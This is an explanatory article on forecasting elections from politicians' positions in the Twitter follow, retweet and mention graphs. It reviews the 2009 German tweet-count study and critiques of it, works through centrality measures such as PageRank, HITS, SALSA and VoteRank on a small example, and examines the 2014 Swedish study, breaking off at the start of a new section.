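# Politicians' positions in the Twitter social graph and the forecasting of elections

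## What is the idea, and where did it come from?

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, is a social media platform where people publish short messages that anyone can read. It opened in 2006, and by the end of that decade politicians were campaigning on it. Since about 2010 researchers have tried to forecast elections from what its users do, mostly by counting messages or classifying their tone. A smaller group studied the connections between accounts, meaning who follows, retweets or mentions whom. Their idea is that a politician with a prominent place in this network should win more votes than one at its edge. The best-known test covered Sweden's national and European Parliament elections of 2014.

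### Accounts, links and graphs

Twitter users can connect their accounts to others in three ways. They can follow an account, which means subscribing to its messages, called tweets, and its owner does not have to follow back. Users can also retweet, which forwards someone else's tweet to their own followers. Finally, they can mention an account by writing its name after an "@" sign, either to address its owner or to refer to them. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) studied a large sample of German political tweets from 2009 and found an "@" sign in 30.8% of them. Retweets were much more common in the sample than on Twitter overall, at 19.1% against an estimated 1.44% of all tweets at the time.

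Accounts and the links between them form a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The graph is directed, because a link from A to B does not imply one from B to A. *On rank statistics of PageRank and MarkovRank* (2021) contains an example in which the nodes are US senators and an edge runs from one senator to another when the first follows the second. The number of edges that point at a node is its in-degree. One senator has an in-degree of 55, which means that 55 colleagues follow that account.

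The same accounts form three different graphs, depending on whether a link represents a follow, a retweet or a mention. For example, a journalist may follow every party leader, mention most of them and retweet none. A follow lasts until someone removes it, whereas retweets and mentions accumulate around particular events. Researchers usually give a link more weight when it represents many retweets.

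Researchers in this literature infer influence from links between accounts, without observing anyone change their mind, and they disagree about what the links represent. *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* (2024) computes three scores for politicians from retweet networks. It uses the total weight of incoming retweets as a sign of attention. It uses PageRank, which counts a link for more when it comes from an account that itself scores highly, to measure structural importance. It uses VoteRank to find the candidates with the strongest support. VoteRank picks accounts one at a time and, after each pick, reduces the voting power of those who backed the chosen account, on the reasoning that a person who supports one politician has less support left for others. The same kind of retweet data is thus taken to show attention, importance or support, depending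 on the calculation. *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2019), a review that pools 45 studies, observes that researchers often interpret scores of this kind as approval or support for a candidate.

### Forecasts and how to judge them

*Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes forecasts from nowcasts by timing. A forecast predicts an outcome that has not happened yet, while a nowcast estimates a present state that nobody has measured directly. For example, a predicted vote share for Angela Merkel's party published a week before polling day is a forecast, and an estimate of her popularity today is a nowcast. Much of the early work did neither. *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* (Gayo-Avello, 2013) reviewed the published attempts and found that researchers had written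 up every one of them after the election, showing how a result that was already known could have been predicted.

Researchers in this field often use two measures to judge forecasts. Correlation (r) runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together along a straight line. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap, in percentage points, between forecast and actual vote shares. A forecast can have a high correlation and still have a large MAE. Suppose three parties win 50, 30 and 20% of the vote and a method had given them 40, 32 and 28%. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the forecast figures lie on a straight line against the real ones. The misses are 10, 2 and 8 points, so the MAE is 6.7 points, which would be a poor result for any polling company. A high correlation therefore shows that a method ranks and spaces the parties sensibly, but not that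 it gets their shares right.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is hard to compare between elections. Gayo-Avello points out that in the 2010 US Senate races, a count of tweets predicted the right winner in Kentucky with an error of 39.6 points, while another Twitter method predicted the wrong winner in California with an error of only 6.3 points.

A new method needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast it must beat to be worth using. For vote shares, Gayo-Avello proposed the simplest one, assuming that every party will repeat its last result. For Germany in 2009, that assumption gives an MAE of 3.75 points. For picking winners in American races, the natural baseline is to predict that the incumbent will win, since incumbents win re-election about nine times out of ten. A method that picks the right winner in 80% of races with an incumbent running therefore does worse than the baseline.

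### Counting tweets in Germany, 2009

The field's founding result came from the 2009 German election. Earlier findings had encouraged the idea that simple counts might predict results. For example, Véronis had found that the number of times the French press named each presidential candidate in 2007 was a better guide to the result than many polls. Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets, published between August 13 and September 19, that named a party in the German parliament or one of the party's leading politicians. They compared each party's share of the tweets with its share of the vote on September 27. A name counted anywhere in the text, even without a link to an account.

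The parties ranked in the same order by tweets as by votes, and the mean absolute error was 1.65 points. Polls did slightly better, but the polling institutes had paid for interviews. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), a forecast of that year's British election, describes the study as the first published attempt to estimate a national result from Twitter and sums up its premise as "more tweets, equals more votes".

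In a short and damaging rebuttal, *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012) argued that the match depended on arbitrary choices. They had collected their own German tweets during the same campaign, and over the same dates and parties they got a similar result, an MAE of 1.51 points. They then added the Pirate Party, which the original study had left out. It was a new party with a large and vocal following online.

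| Party | Share of votes (%) | Share of mentions, Tumasjan and colleagues (%) | Share of mentions with the Pirates, Jungherr and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 28.4 | 30.1 | 18.6 |
| CSU (their Bavarian sister party) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 24.0 | 26.6 | 14.7 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 15.2 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
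| Pirate Party | 2.1 | left out | 34.8 |

The vote shares here count only votes for these seven parties. Including the Pirates raises the MAE above 9 points, and a forecaster who trusted the method would have expected the Pirates to lead the next government.

Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the objection that leaving out the Pirates was common sense because nobody in 2009 expected them to enter parliament. They replied that such common sense probably came from opinion polls, and that a method that needs polls to decide which parties to count is hardly an independent alternative to polls.

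They also varied the dates. The original window opened on an arbitrary Thursday and closed eight days before the vote. Extending the count to election day raised the MAE from 1.51 to 2.13 points, although the extra days ought to have helped. Using only September 17 to 19 raised it to 3.34. Even that is slightly better than the 3.75 points from assuming the previous result would repeat, so the tweets did carry some information about established parties. This criticism therefore seems less serious than the first, which showed with the Pirates that a party can dominate the conversation on Twitter and have almost no voters.

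Tumasjan and colleagues replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012) that the evidence supported their conclusions. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, was unconvinced and noted that they had softened their claim. They now said that tweets should complement polls and that the prediction had not been their paper's main finding. Later tweet counts elsewhere had mixed results. Gayo-Avello calculated that in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, counting tweets was more accurate than a baseline that assumed the previous result would repeat, but it was less accurate in Singapore and in two American elections. In one of the American elections, the tweet count had an error of 17.12 points, compared with 8.85 for the baseline.

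### From counting messages to reading links

Tumasjan and colleagues hinted at a different approach at the end of the 2009 study, where they suggested that the number of followers and the rate of retweets might be Twitter's "currency". *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2011), a longer version of the study, developed the idea. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that blogs cannot pool scattered information as a market does, because they lack prices. Tumasjan and colleagues replied that followers and retweets partly play the role of prices. People follow accounts they find worthwhile, drop those they do not, and pass on what seems valuable, so a count of links reflects many small judgements. The supporting evidence was thin, consisting of one study of an account that forecast the stock market, whose follower numbers rose and fell with its accuracy.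 That evidence concerned the quality of information, and it does not show whether people follow politicians for the same reason.

Links were also practical to work with, because software of the time misread sarcasm and struggled to tell praise from abuse, and a researcher who uses links can skip the text. Skoric and colleagues point out that link data also covers "lurkers", users who read without posting, whose connections may still reveal their leanings. They add that opinion surveys treat every answer as equal, although some people sway others, and a graph can represent that difference. Outside election forecasting, *Analysis of multiview legislative networks with structured matrix factorization* (2015) presents a method that ranks politicians in a legislature by influence, using only the links among them.

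Twitter itself popularised the idea. On the eve of the US midterm elections of November 2014, Twitter (2014) published an interactive graphic with the claim that a politician's network is a key measure of influence. It showed more than 1,600 accounts of members of Congress, governors and candidates. The largest circles represented the politicians with the most mutual follows, where two accounts follow each other. Among those up for election, John Shimkus, a congressman from Illinois, had the most mutual follows, with 165.

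The graphic illustrates well both the idea and what can go wrong with it. It shows only links between politicians, so a congressman can enlarge his circle by following his colleagues back, without persuading any voters. The links also depended heavily on party. Of the 581 Republicans, 85% had no mutual connection with any Democrat, and 86% of the 546 Democrats had none with any Republican. Shimkus was unusual in that Democrats made up 13% of his mutual follows. The graphic came with no comparison between circle size and the vote.

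Forecasting an election from such a picture requires a four-step argument, and each step is an assumption that would need testing.

1. Support produces attention. People who favour a politician read about her and talk about her more than others do. The assumption is that little of the attention comes from opponents, reporters or the merely curious. The Pirate Party is already a warning here, with more than a third of the mentions and about 2% of the votes.

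2. Attention produces links. People who notice a politician go on to follow, retweet or mention her. This assumes that those who do so resemble the electorate, or at least differ from it in the same way for every party. In the German data 4% of users wrote more than 40% of the messages. In June 2009, according to market research that Tumasjan and colleagues cite, 71% of the country's 1.8 million Twitter users had visited the site just once.

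3. Links accumulate on popular politicians. Here there is some evidence about the mechanism. Researchers who studied Spain's 2011 election in *Characterizing and modeling an electoral campaign in the context of Twitter* (2013) found that a very small fraction of users drove the collective attention. They modelled the growth of the politicians' networks by a form of preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to accounts that already have many. But if links attract links, an early start or a famous name can turn into a large lead that owes little to current popularity, so the assumption is that the lead still reflects what the public thinks.

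4. Position therefore predicts votes. This assumes that what holds on the platform holds at the ballot box, in a future election as well as a past one. It also assumes that the links add something to what the last result already gives away.

A correlation between position and votes could appear even if the first three assumptions were false. A large party has more politicians, more staff and more press coverage than a small one. It would get more links and votes even if all its links came from its own members and journalists.

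## How is a politician's influence computed from the graph?

A forecaster who uses the social graph starts with a list of politicians, then chooses which accounts to include and which kind of link to use. She collects the links, gives each politician a score, adds up the scores by party and converts the totals into predicted vote shares. Most of the mathematics is in the scoring, but the other steps can change the forecast just as much.

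### Choosing the accounts and the links

A party with more politicians on the list has more chances to collect links. The dataset used in *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* has 181 accounts for Fratelli d'Italia, the right-wing party that came first, and 30 for the centrist alliance of Azione and Italia Viva. Lists also leave out politicians who do not use Twitter. The late-2012 British data in *Analysis of multiview legislative networks with structured matrix factorization* covers 416 of the 650 members of parliament (MPs), with more Labour accounts (185) than Conservative ones (172), although the Conservatives then held more seats.

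The forecaster also has to decide which other accounts to include in the graph. The British data contains only MPs, so an MP's in-degree is the number of colleagues who link to that MP. This may reflect the MP's standing in parliament, but it doesn't count links from voters. Adding every account that links to a politician would bring in voters, along with journalists, foreigners and automated accounts.

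A politician's measured influence also depends on which type of link the graph uses. An average British MP in the data followed 65 others, mentioned 26 and retweeted 9. According to the same source, researchers usually discard the follow network because it captures patterns of conversation poorly. It does have the advantage of changing slowly. *Predicting elections from social media* (2018), which tested several methods in India, Pakistan and Malaysia, found that network information stayed stable through sudden surges of political discussion. That stability is useful for a forecast in a quiet week, but it could also hide a late swing.

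People can retweet or mention the same politician many times, so computing influence also requires deciding how to weight repeats. In the Italian data, every retweet counts equally, so a fan who retweets a candidate a hundred times adds a hundred to her total. In the British data, the weight is the logarithm of the count, so the hundredth retweet adds much less than the second.

Researchers may then prune the graph to remove links that could have arisen by chance. In the Italian case, they applied four statistical filters and kept only the links that passed all of them. For the campaign period, this cut the graph from 183,688 accounts to 18,150 and from about 1.37 million links to 56,953. Pruning makes sense for finding communities but is more doubtful for forecasting votes, because an ordinary voter who retweets one politician once is likely to disappear from the graph, while a devoted activist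 stays.

### Collecting the links

Twitter's own engineers could see the whole graph. Gupta, Goel and colleagues (2013) reported in *WTF* that it had more than 20 billion follow links between active users in August 2012. The company kept all of it in the memory of a single server, using about five bytes per link.

Outside researchers had to request the Twitter graph piece by piece, under limits on how much they could download at a time. They usually downloaded the lists of politicians' followers and either stopped there or went on to those followers' own follower lists. Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), in *Longitudinal Network Centrality Using Incomplete Data*, followed this procedure for 21 accounts and found 1.9 million different followers. Together, those followers had up to 507 million followers of their own, and he estimated that downloading them would take six months.

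The number of followers is on every public profile, so a researcher can read it without downloading any of the graph's links. Any more complicated measure has to add enough information to justify the crawl.

### In-degree and PageRank

*Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 300 ways to score the nodes of a graph. Five of them are relevant here, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a graph contains the accounts of five voters (v1 to v5) and two politicians (A and B). Voters v1, v2 and v3 follow A, v4 follows B, and v5 follows both. A follows B, and B follows nobody.

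In-degree in this graph is the follower count. A has four followers (v1, v2, v3 and v5) and B has three (v4, v5 and A), so A has 57% of the seven links. When links have weights, researchers add up the weights instead and call the sum in-strength. In *Axioms for Centrality*, Boldi and Vigna (2013) compare in-degree to majority voting, with each link as a vote. They warn that spam can easily inflate it, but they consider it a good baseline that has sometimes outperformed more sophisticated measures. Unlike a voter in a majority vote, however, a Twitter user can follow any number of politicians.

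PageRank, which the founders of Google devised to rank web pages, also takes into account who the followers are. Imagine someone who wanders through the graph. At each step she usually picks one of the accounts that the current account follows and moves there, but now and then she jumps to an account chosen at random from the whole graph. An account's PageRank is the share of her time that she spends on it in the long run:

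PR(x) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum of PR(y)/out(y) over every follower y of x)

Here N is the number of accounts and out(y) is the number of accounts that y follows. The formula divides each follower's score equally among the accounts it follows. The damping factor, d, is the probability that a random surfer follows a link rather than jumping to a random account, and researchers commonly set it at 0.85. Because the scores depend on each other, a computer starts every account at 1/N and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

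In the example, B follows nobody, so the wanderer has no link to take from there. The common solution is to spread B's weight evenly over all seven accounts, as if B followed everyone. The five voters have no followers, so they all have the same score, s. The politicians' scores are then:

- A = s + 0.85 × (s + s + s + s/2) = 3.975s
- B = s + 0.85 × (s + s/2 + 3.975s) = 5.654s

All seven scores must add up to 1, so 14.629s = 1 and s is about 0.068. That gives A a score of about 0.27 and B about 0.39, so B ranks higher even though A has more followers.

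The reversal comes from A's link to B. A follows only B, so B receives 0.85 times A's score, which makes up 60% of B's total. Without that link, A would lead by 0.35 to 0.20. If A also followed nine other accounts, none of which followed anyone, B would receive a tenth as much from A, and A would stay ahead. PageRank therefore gives a large advantage to someone followed by a well-followed politician, especially if that politician follows few people.

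Passing weight along links is harder to justify for votes than for web pages, where a link from an important site is a kind of recommendation. Three of A's four followers have shown no interest in B, yet their weight passes through A to B. A might follow B because they are rivals, or because B leads A's party.

The result also depends on settings that have nothing to do with politics. In this graph, B leads only if the damping factor is above 2/7 (about 0.29). How the calculation treats accounts that follow nobody matters more. Boldi and Vigna mention the alternative of giving each such account a link to itself. The wanderer then stays at B until she makes a random jump, and the scores become 0.81 for B and 0.09 for A.

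The measures also differ in real data. Steinert-Threlkeld cites a study of 41 million Twitter users in which follower counts and PageRank produced different rankings. In the Italian retweet data, politicians' in-strength before the campaign correlated at 0.76 with their in-strength after the election. For PageRank the correlation was only 0.48, so the date of the data would have mattered more to a forecaster who relied on PageRank.

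### HITS

HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search), which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for web search, gives every account two scores. The authority score describes it as a receiver of links and the hub score as a source of them:

authority(x) = the sum of hub(y) over every follower y of x

hub(y) = the sum of authority(x) over every account x that y follows

An account is a good hub if it links to good authorities, and a good authority if good hubs link to it. The calculation starts with every score at 1 and alternates between the two formulas, scaling the scores down after each round to stop them from growing indefinitely. In the first round of the example, v5 gets a hub score of 2 because it follows two politicians, and the other followers get 1. A's authority score is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 and B's is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Without scaling, the next round gives 24 and 17. As shares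 of the total, the scores settle at 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. A's lead is larger than under in-degree because following A makes v1, v2 and v3 better hubs.

This reinforcement can let a small, densely connected group dominate the HITS ranking even if it is of little importance overall, as Lempel and Moran (2000) showed in *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect*. They called such a group a tightly knit community. Their most relevant test for politics used web pages that a search engine returned for "abortion". The top ten HITS authorities were all pro-life sites. SALSA, their alternative, returned six pro-choice and four pro-life sites from the same collection.

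A party with very loyal activists could have the same effect on Twitter. Suppose ten activists each follow all ten candidates of a small party, while 60 voters follow the only candidate of another party and nobody follows both parties. After the first round, each of the small party's candidates has an authority score of 100 and the popular candidate has 60. After the second round, the scores are 10,000 and 3,600, and her relative score keeps shrinking towards zero. A forecast based on HITS scores would therefore give her no votes, even though she has six times as many followers as any rival.

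### SALSA

SALSA (Stochastic Approach for Link-Structure Analysis), the measure used in the Swedish forecasts of 2014, keeps the distinction between hubs and authorities but replaces the reinforcement with a random walk. In each step, the walker moves from a politician to a random follower, then to a random account that this follower follows. A politician's authority score is the share of time the walker spends on her in the long run.

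In the example, a walker at A has a 3/4 chance of choosing v1, v2 or v3, who follow only A, so she returns to A. She has a 1/4 chance of choosing v5, from whom she goes to A or B with equal probability. Her chance of moving from A to B is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. From B, she can move to A only through v5, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In the long run she must move from A to B as often as from B to A, so A's score divided by 8 equals B's score divided by 6. The scores are 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B, or 0.57 and 0.43.

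These are exactly the shares of followers, and that is no accident. Lempel and Moran proved that when the graph is connected and the links have no weights, a SALSA authority score is proportional to in-degree:

SALSA(x) = in(x)/L

Here in(x) is the in-degree of x and L is the total number of links. "Connected" means that the walker can reach any politician from any other through shared followers, in one or more steps.

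Suppose the walker's chance of being at each politician x is in(x)/L. She goes back along one of the in(x) links that point to x, choosing each with probability 1/in(x), so her chance of going back along any particular link in the graph is 1/L. She therefore reaches a follower y, who has out(y) links, with probability out(y)/L. She leaves along each of those links with probability 1/out(y), so her chance of going forward along any particular link is also 1/L. Politician x has in(x) incoming links, so her chance of arriving at x is again in(x)/L. The distribution does not change from one step to the next, and in a connected graph it is the only one with this property.

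SALSA on a connected follow graph produces the same shares as counting followers, so a forecaster doesn't need to run the random walk. With weighted links, such as repeated retweets, the score is proportional to in-strength, the total weight of a politician's incoming links.

SALSA differs from in-degree when the graph has separate components, which are groups of politicians not connected by any chain of shared followers. Lempel and Moran's method divides the total score between components in proportion to the number of authorities (here, politicians) in each, and then within each component in proportion to in-degree. Suppose v5 follows only A. A then has four followers and B has two, but nobody follows both. Each politician is a separate component, so SALSA gives each a score of 0.50.

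If v5 also follows B, the two components join and the scores return to 0.57 and 0.43. B's score has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43 even though she gained a follower. SALSA therefore violates Boldi and Vigna's proposed axiom that a new link to an account should always raise its score. The problem is probably rare in large follow graphs, where many users follow politicians from several parties. It is more likely in retweet graphs such as the Italian campaign graph, which had 377 disconnected components after pruning.

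Lempel and Moran wanted SALSA to find the ten best websites on a broad topic, and they made no claim about the ranking of the rest. A forecaster, however, needs the right proportions for every politician on the list. Lempel and Moran attributed much of the quality of their results to assembling the graph carefully. They ignored 38% of the links they examined, including advertisements and links within a single website. A forecaster might similarly remove follows between members of the same party, which resemble links within a website.

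### How Twitter used SALSA

Twitter used SALSA for a different purpose: its "Who to Follow" service, opened in the summer of 2010, suggests accounts that a user might like to follow. Gupta and colleagues describe the service in two stages.

The first stage finds the user's "circle of trust" with a random walk similar to personalised PageRank, in which the wanderer always jumps back to the starting account instead of a random one, so the scores measure closeness to that account. In the example, a walk from v4 can reach B but never A. A walk from v1 gives A 0.33 and B 0.28, if the wanderer also returns to v1 whenever she gets stuck at B. A politician's score can therefore differ from user to user.

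In the second stage, the service takes about 500 top accounts from the circle of trust as hubs, and everyone they follow as authorities. It runs SALSA on this small graph and suggests the authorities with the highest scores. The engineers' reasoning is that a user is likely to follow accounts that similar people follow. In a controlled experiment on a small fraction of traffic over several months, they compared how often users accepted suggestions from this method and from four others, including personalised PageRank alone. They reported that the SALSA method had performed well in production.

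Calculations on this scale rely on approximation. *Fast Incremental and Personalized PageRank over Distributed Main Memory Databases* (Bahmani, Chowdhury and Goel, 2010) analyses ways to estimate PageRank, personalised PageRank and SALSA by simulating random walks and updating the results as new links arrive.

SALSA's success at Twitter is evidence that it can predict whom people will follow, but not how they will vote. Gupta and colleagues write that most users follow others because of shared interests, and they prefer the name "interest graph" to "social graph". By early 2013 Twitter's recommendation service was creating millions of connections a day, so part of any politician's in-degree reflects Twitter's suggestions. Since these suggestions favour accounts that similar users already follow, they probably helped well-known politicians more than obscure ones.

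### VoteRank

*Identifying a set of influential spreaders in complex networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced VoteRank, a method for finding a group of accounts that could spread information widely. The top accounts in an ordinary ranking are often close together in the graph and reach the same people, so adding the second to the first may reach few new people.

Every account starts with a voting ability of 1. An account's score is the sum of the voting abilities of its followers:

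score(x) = the sum of ability(y) over every follower y of x

The account with the highest score wins the round and takes no further part as a candidate or voter. Each of its followers then loses some voting ability, down to a minimum of zero, before the next round. In directed graphs the loss is 1 divided by the average number of accounts that each account follows, according to *Identifying influential patents in citation networks using enhanced VoteRank centrality* (2018).

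In the example, A wins the first round by 4 to 3. There are seven links and seven accounts, so the average is one link per account and each of A's followers loses its entire vote. In the second round, B gets only v4's vote, because v5 lost its vote after the first round and A can no longer vote. B still comes second, but with a score of 1 instead of 3.

VoteRank's first winner is always the account with the highest in-degree. *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey, points out that the method reduces to ranking by degree if every account keeps the same voting ability. How far the two rankings differ depends on how dense the graph is. Accounts in the Italian campaign graph had 7.4 links on average, so a voter would lose about 13% of a full vote after supporting a winner. After pruning, the average was 3.1 and the loss would be 32%. Pruning the data therefore also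 changes how strongly VoteRank penalises politicians who share supporters, such as two candidates from the same party.

The table compares the results for the example. The last column shows the vote share A would receive if the forecaster split the vote between the two politicians in proportion to their scores.

| Measure | A | B | A's share of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 4 | 3 | 57 |
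| SALSA | 0.57 | 0.43 | 57 |
| HITS (authority) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 62 |
| PageRank, B's weight spread evenly | 0.27 | 0.39 | 41 |
| PageRank, B linked to itself | 0.09 | 0.81 | 10 |
| VoteRank | first | second | none, as it gives an order |

The graph is the same in every row, but A's forecast ranges from 10% to 62%. A real graph would probably produce smaller differences, because most politicians have many followers and each link matters less. The example still shows why a forecaster should choose the measure before she knows the election result. If she tries several and reports the one that fits best, some of the fit will be luck.

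### What an incomplete crawl does to the scores

Accounts missing from the crawl can change the SALSA scores but not the follower counts on the politicians' profiles. Suppose the crawl of the example graph misses v1 and v2. A then appears to have two followers and B three, and SALSA reverses their order, giving A 0.40 and B 0.60. If the crawl misses only v5, the graph splits into two components and SALSA gives each politician 0.50. In both cases, the profiles would still show 4 followers for A and 3 for B. On a connected graph, SALSA only counts the followers in the crawl, so the profile's follower count, which is free, is better than SALSA on an incomplete crawl.

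PageRank also has a problem with accounts at the edge of a crawl, which appear to follow nobody because the researcher never downloaded the lists of accounts they follow. Each of them needs the same kind of arbitrary treatment as B in the example. Steinert-Threlkeld cites a comparison of sampling methods on four networks, in which a sample had to contain more than half of all nodes before its characteristics matched those of the full network. Most outside researchers could collect nowhere near that much of Twitter.

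He proposes a compromise, neighbour cumulative indegree centrality (NCC). It adds up the in-degrees of an account's followers:

NCC(x) = the sum of in(y) over every follower y of x

This measure partly accounts for how well connected the followers are, as PageRank does, but it needs only one round of downloads. The researcher collects the politicians' follower lists and reads each follower's follower count from their profile. In the example the voters have no followers, so A scores 0 and B scores 4, all of it from A. If every voter had ten followers outside the graph, A would score 40 and B 24, so the ranking depends on people who may have no connection with the election.

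Steinert-Threlkeld tested NCC on simulated networks of 100 to 10,000 nodes, whose follower counts were as unequal as those in a sample of Twitter data. Ranking accounts by NCC preserved 70 to 90% of the order that PageRank and two other measures produced from the full network. NCC improved on in-degree by about 26% for each of the other two measures, but only 8% for PageRank. It also did better than in-degree on samples of the networks.

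He then applied it to 21 real accounts, 19 of activists in Egypt and Bahrain and two of the Bahraini government, from January 11 to April 5, 2011, the period of the Arab Spring protests. Twitter did not reveal when one account had begun to follow another, but it listed followers from the most recent follow to the earliest and gave the date each follower had joined Twitter. Since nobody can follow an account before joining Twitter, each follower must have followed after the joining dates of everyone below them in the list. From this he reconstructed how many followers each of the 21 accounts had on each day, and he compared these counts with the true ones, which Twitter had recorded in the accounts' old tweets.

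The reconstruction explained 98% of the variation in the true follower counts, although it usually found only about 68% of the followers, since some users had later unfollowed or closed their accounts. The missing followers would not matter much for vote shares if every politician lost the same proportion. But the reconstructed counts matched the true ones less consistently during the protests, and an election campaign may cause similar disruption.

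This validation supports the reconstruction of past follower counts, which helps in studying the graph as it was just before a past election. It does not test whether NCC ranks real accounts as PageRank would, because that would have required the full graph. The evidence on this comes from the simulations and from earlier work on complete networks, which he says agrees with them. He also recommends using the order of the accounts rather than their raw scores. The order is enough for studying who is most influential, but a forecaster needs to know how far apart the parties are.

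### From scores to vote shares

Once each politician has a score, the usual way to forecast the result for a party is:

share(P) = 100 × (the total score of party P) / (the total score of all parties)

Adding up the scores favours parties with many accounts on the list. Suppose one party has 30 accounts with an average score of 100 and another has 181 accounts with an average of 50. The totals are 3,000 and 9,050, so the first party's predicted share of the vote is 25%. If the forecaster uses averages instead, its predicted share is 67%. Neither method is obviously right, because a party may have many accounts on the list because it is strong, or only because the person who compiled the list was thorough.

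Scores are very uneven within parties. During the Italian campaign, politicians' in-strength in the pruned graph averaged 178, with a median of 31 and a maximum of 3,388. A party's total therefore depends mostly on a few famous people, and leaving out one leader would lower it more than leaving out dozens of backbenchers.

Another problem is that a party total counts people more than once. If a voter follows ten candidates of the same party, she adds ten to its total, though she has only one vote. Steinert-Threlkeld's 21 accounts had 4.2 million follower links from 1.9 million people, an average of 2.2 per person. A forecaster can avoid this by counting each person once per party, or by dividing each person's vote between the politicians she follows. In the example, dividing votes gives A 3.5 and B 2.5, because v5 gives each of them half a vote. If the forecaster also leaves out A's link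 to B, on the grounds that A is a politician and not a voter, B falls to 1.5 and A's share rises from 58% to 70%.

The choice of parties also affects the shares, since adding one party to the denominator can reduce everyone else's share, as the Pirate Party did in the German tweet counts. With PageRank, the forecaster also has to rescale the politicians' scores, because some of the total score belongs to voters. In the example, the two politicians together have only 0.66 of the total, and rescaling their scores gives 41% and 59%.

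The formula also assumes that a follower is worth the same number of votes in every party, although Twitter use is more common among some parties' voters than others'. A forecaster could estimate a separate rate for each party from the previous election, but then some of the forecast's accuracy would come from the old result rather than from the graph. Researchers who report only a correlation can skip the conversion to percentages, because dividing every party's total by the same number leaves r unchanged.

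## What did the Swedish study of 2014 find, and how strong is the result?

Sweden voted twice in 2014, for the European Parliament on May 25 and for its own parliament, the Riksdag, on September 14. *Predicting Swedish Elections with Twitter* (Dokoohaki, Zikou and colleagues, 2015) compared both results with politicians' positions in the Twitter graph. It found a correlation of 0.79 for the European election and 0.65 for the national one, and described the relationship as strong. Two years later, Phillips and colleagues called these correlations "relatively poor".

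Both descriptions are defensible. Which one is more useful depends mainly on how well a forecaster could have done without Twitter, which for the national election was very well.

### How Swedes vote

Swedes vote for parties, which win seats in proportion to their votes. The media researcher Larsson, in *Green light for interaction*, notes that a party needs 4% of the vote to enter the Riksdag. Voters can also mark a candidate's name on the party's list, and a candidate marked by 5% of the party's voters can move ahead of those placed higher. This rarely changes who wins a seat. Sandberg and Ohberg (2017), in *The role of gender in online campaigning*, report that only one candidate won a seat this way in 2014. A popular politician therefore matters mostly through the votes she brings to her party, so anyone who forecasts from politicians' accounts must at some point turn data about politicians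 into predictions about parties.

The table shows the official results. The national shares for 2010 come from the Swedish election research programme's fact sheet *Valresultat i Sverige 1921–2014* (Svenska Valforskningsprogrammet, 2018). Those for 2014 come from *Supervalåret 2014* (Berg and Oscarsson, 2015), a report for Statistics Sweden. Larsson counted the followers of each party's official account on August 14, 2014, a month before the national election. He also gives the Pirate Party's share for 2010. The party's 2014 votes are included in the total for small parties, so the table shows only an upper limit for its share that year.

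| Party | National 2010 (%) | European, May 2014 (%) | National, September 2014 (%) | Twitter followers, August 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 30.7 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 38,728 |
| Moderates (conservative) | 30.1 | 13.7 | 23.3 | 32,133 |
| Sweden Democrats (populist right) | 5.7 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 13,008 |
| Greens | 7.3 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 18,090 |
| Centre Party | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 17,746 |
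| Left Party | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 30,483 |
| Liberals | 7.0 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 17,666 |
| Christian Democrats | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 14,704 |
| Feminist Initiative | 0.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 25,537 |
| Pirate Party | 0.65 | under 3 | under 1 | 38,795 |

The first eight parties held seats in the Riksdag before and after the 2014 election. Feminist Initiative won a seat in the European Parliament in May but missed the 4% threshold in September.

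### What the researchers did

Dokoohaki and colleagues noted that few forecasters had looked at the links in conversations involving politicians. They expected the density of conversation about a party and its members to reflect the party's popularity, and changes in these interactions to show when a politician was gaining or losing ground.

They scored the accounts from their links using what they call a well-known link prediction algorithm, which estimates which new links are likely to form. The paper's full title mentions "stochastic link structure analysis", which nearly matches the full name of SALSA, the random walk that Twitter ran to suggest accounts to its users. The scores covered the political accounts and the accounts around them in the graph. If the graph was connected and its links had no weights, counting links would have given the same scores.

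Phillips and colleagues report that Dokoohaki and colleagues had data on 130,000 users but restricted the analysis to politicians' accounts. The 130,000 accounts probably made up the graph, and only the politicians in it received scores. Even if every account had belonged to a different eligible voter, they would have made up 1.8% of the electorate. The paper appeared in 2015, after both elections, so it shows how well the graph matched two results that were already public.

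The size of the graph is a poor guide to how reliable the correlations are. Each correlation is calculated from pairs of scores and vote shares, and a party supplies only one pair, even if thousands of users contribute to its score. If the units were parties, each correlation therefore rests on about eight pairs, or nine or ten with Feminist Initiative and the Pirates.

If the units were individual politicians, there could have been hundreds of pairs, but they would not be independent evidence. Voters in a party-list system choose among parties, so the results of politicians from the same party rise and fall together, and differ mainly because of the places the party gave them on its list. The calculations below assume the units were eight parties, which seems the natural reading of a forecast of vote shares.

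### Who was on Twitter

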